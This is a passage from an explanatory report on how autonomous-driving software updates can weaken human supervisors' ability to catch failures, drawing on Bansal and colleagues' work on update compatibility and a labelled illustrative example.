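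Given these studies, it is unsafe to assume that a supervisor's coverage will stay the same after an update. The studies do not measure how much coverage falls for a given improvement in the driving. A company that uses test operators could measure this by occasionally staging a harmless fault on a closed track, with both the old and new releases, and recording how many operators respond in time.

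### When an update makes a person's experience out of date

An alert supervisor can also miss a failure, because people learn where a system tends to fail and concentrate their checks there. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when an update changes where a system fails. Online participants repeatedly decided whether to accept an AI's recommendation or work out the answer themselves, and lost more by accepting a wrong answer than they gained by accepting a right one. With practice, they learned to recognise the cases where the AI was unreliable.

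The experimenters then replaced the AI with a more accurate one. The person and the AI together did better if the new AI made errors only in cases where participants already distrusted the old one. If some of its errors were in cases where the old AI had been right, their joint performance could fall, because participants still trusted the AI in those cases.

Invented figures show how this could happen in a test car. Suppose the old controller makes 20 dangerous mistakes, all at junctions without markings, and an operator who expects trouble there corrects 19. The new controller makes ten, four at such junctions and six when merging. The operator corrects all four at the junctions but only three of the six when merging. The new controller makes half as many mistakes, but the number left uncorrected rises from one to three.

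Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors. They found that ordinary retraining introduced new errors in predicting reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk. Penalizing new errors during training raised the score but sometimes reduced accuracy.

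The participants made quick decisions on a screen rather than controlling a vehicle, so the size of the effect does not carry over to driving. The cause also differs from the one in the simulated car, whose lidar monitor did not rely on expectations that an update could upset. But new errors matter for both types of monitor, because they can raise the accident rate with a lidar monitor too. An operator should therefore mark every hazard that the previous release would have handled correctly, which it can check by replaying the scene with the old software. It should also tell its test operators and remote assistants where the new errors occur before they supervise the new release.
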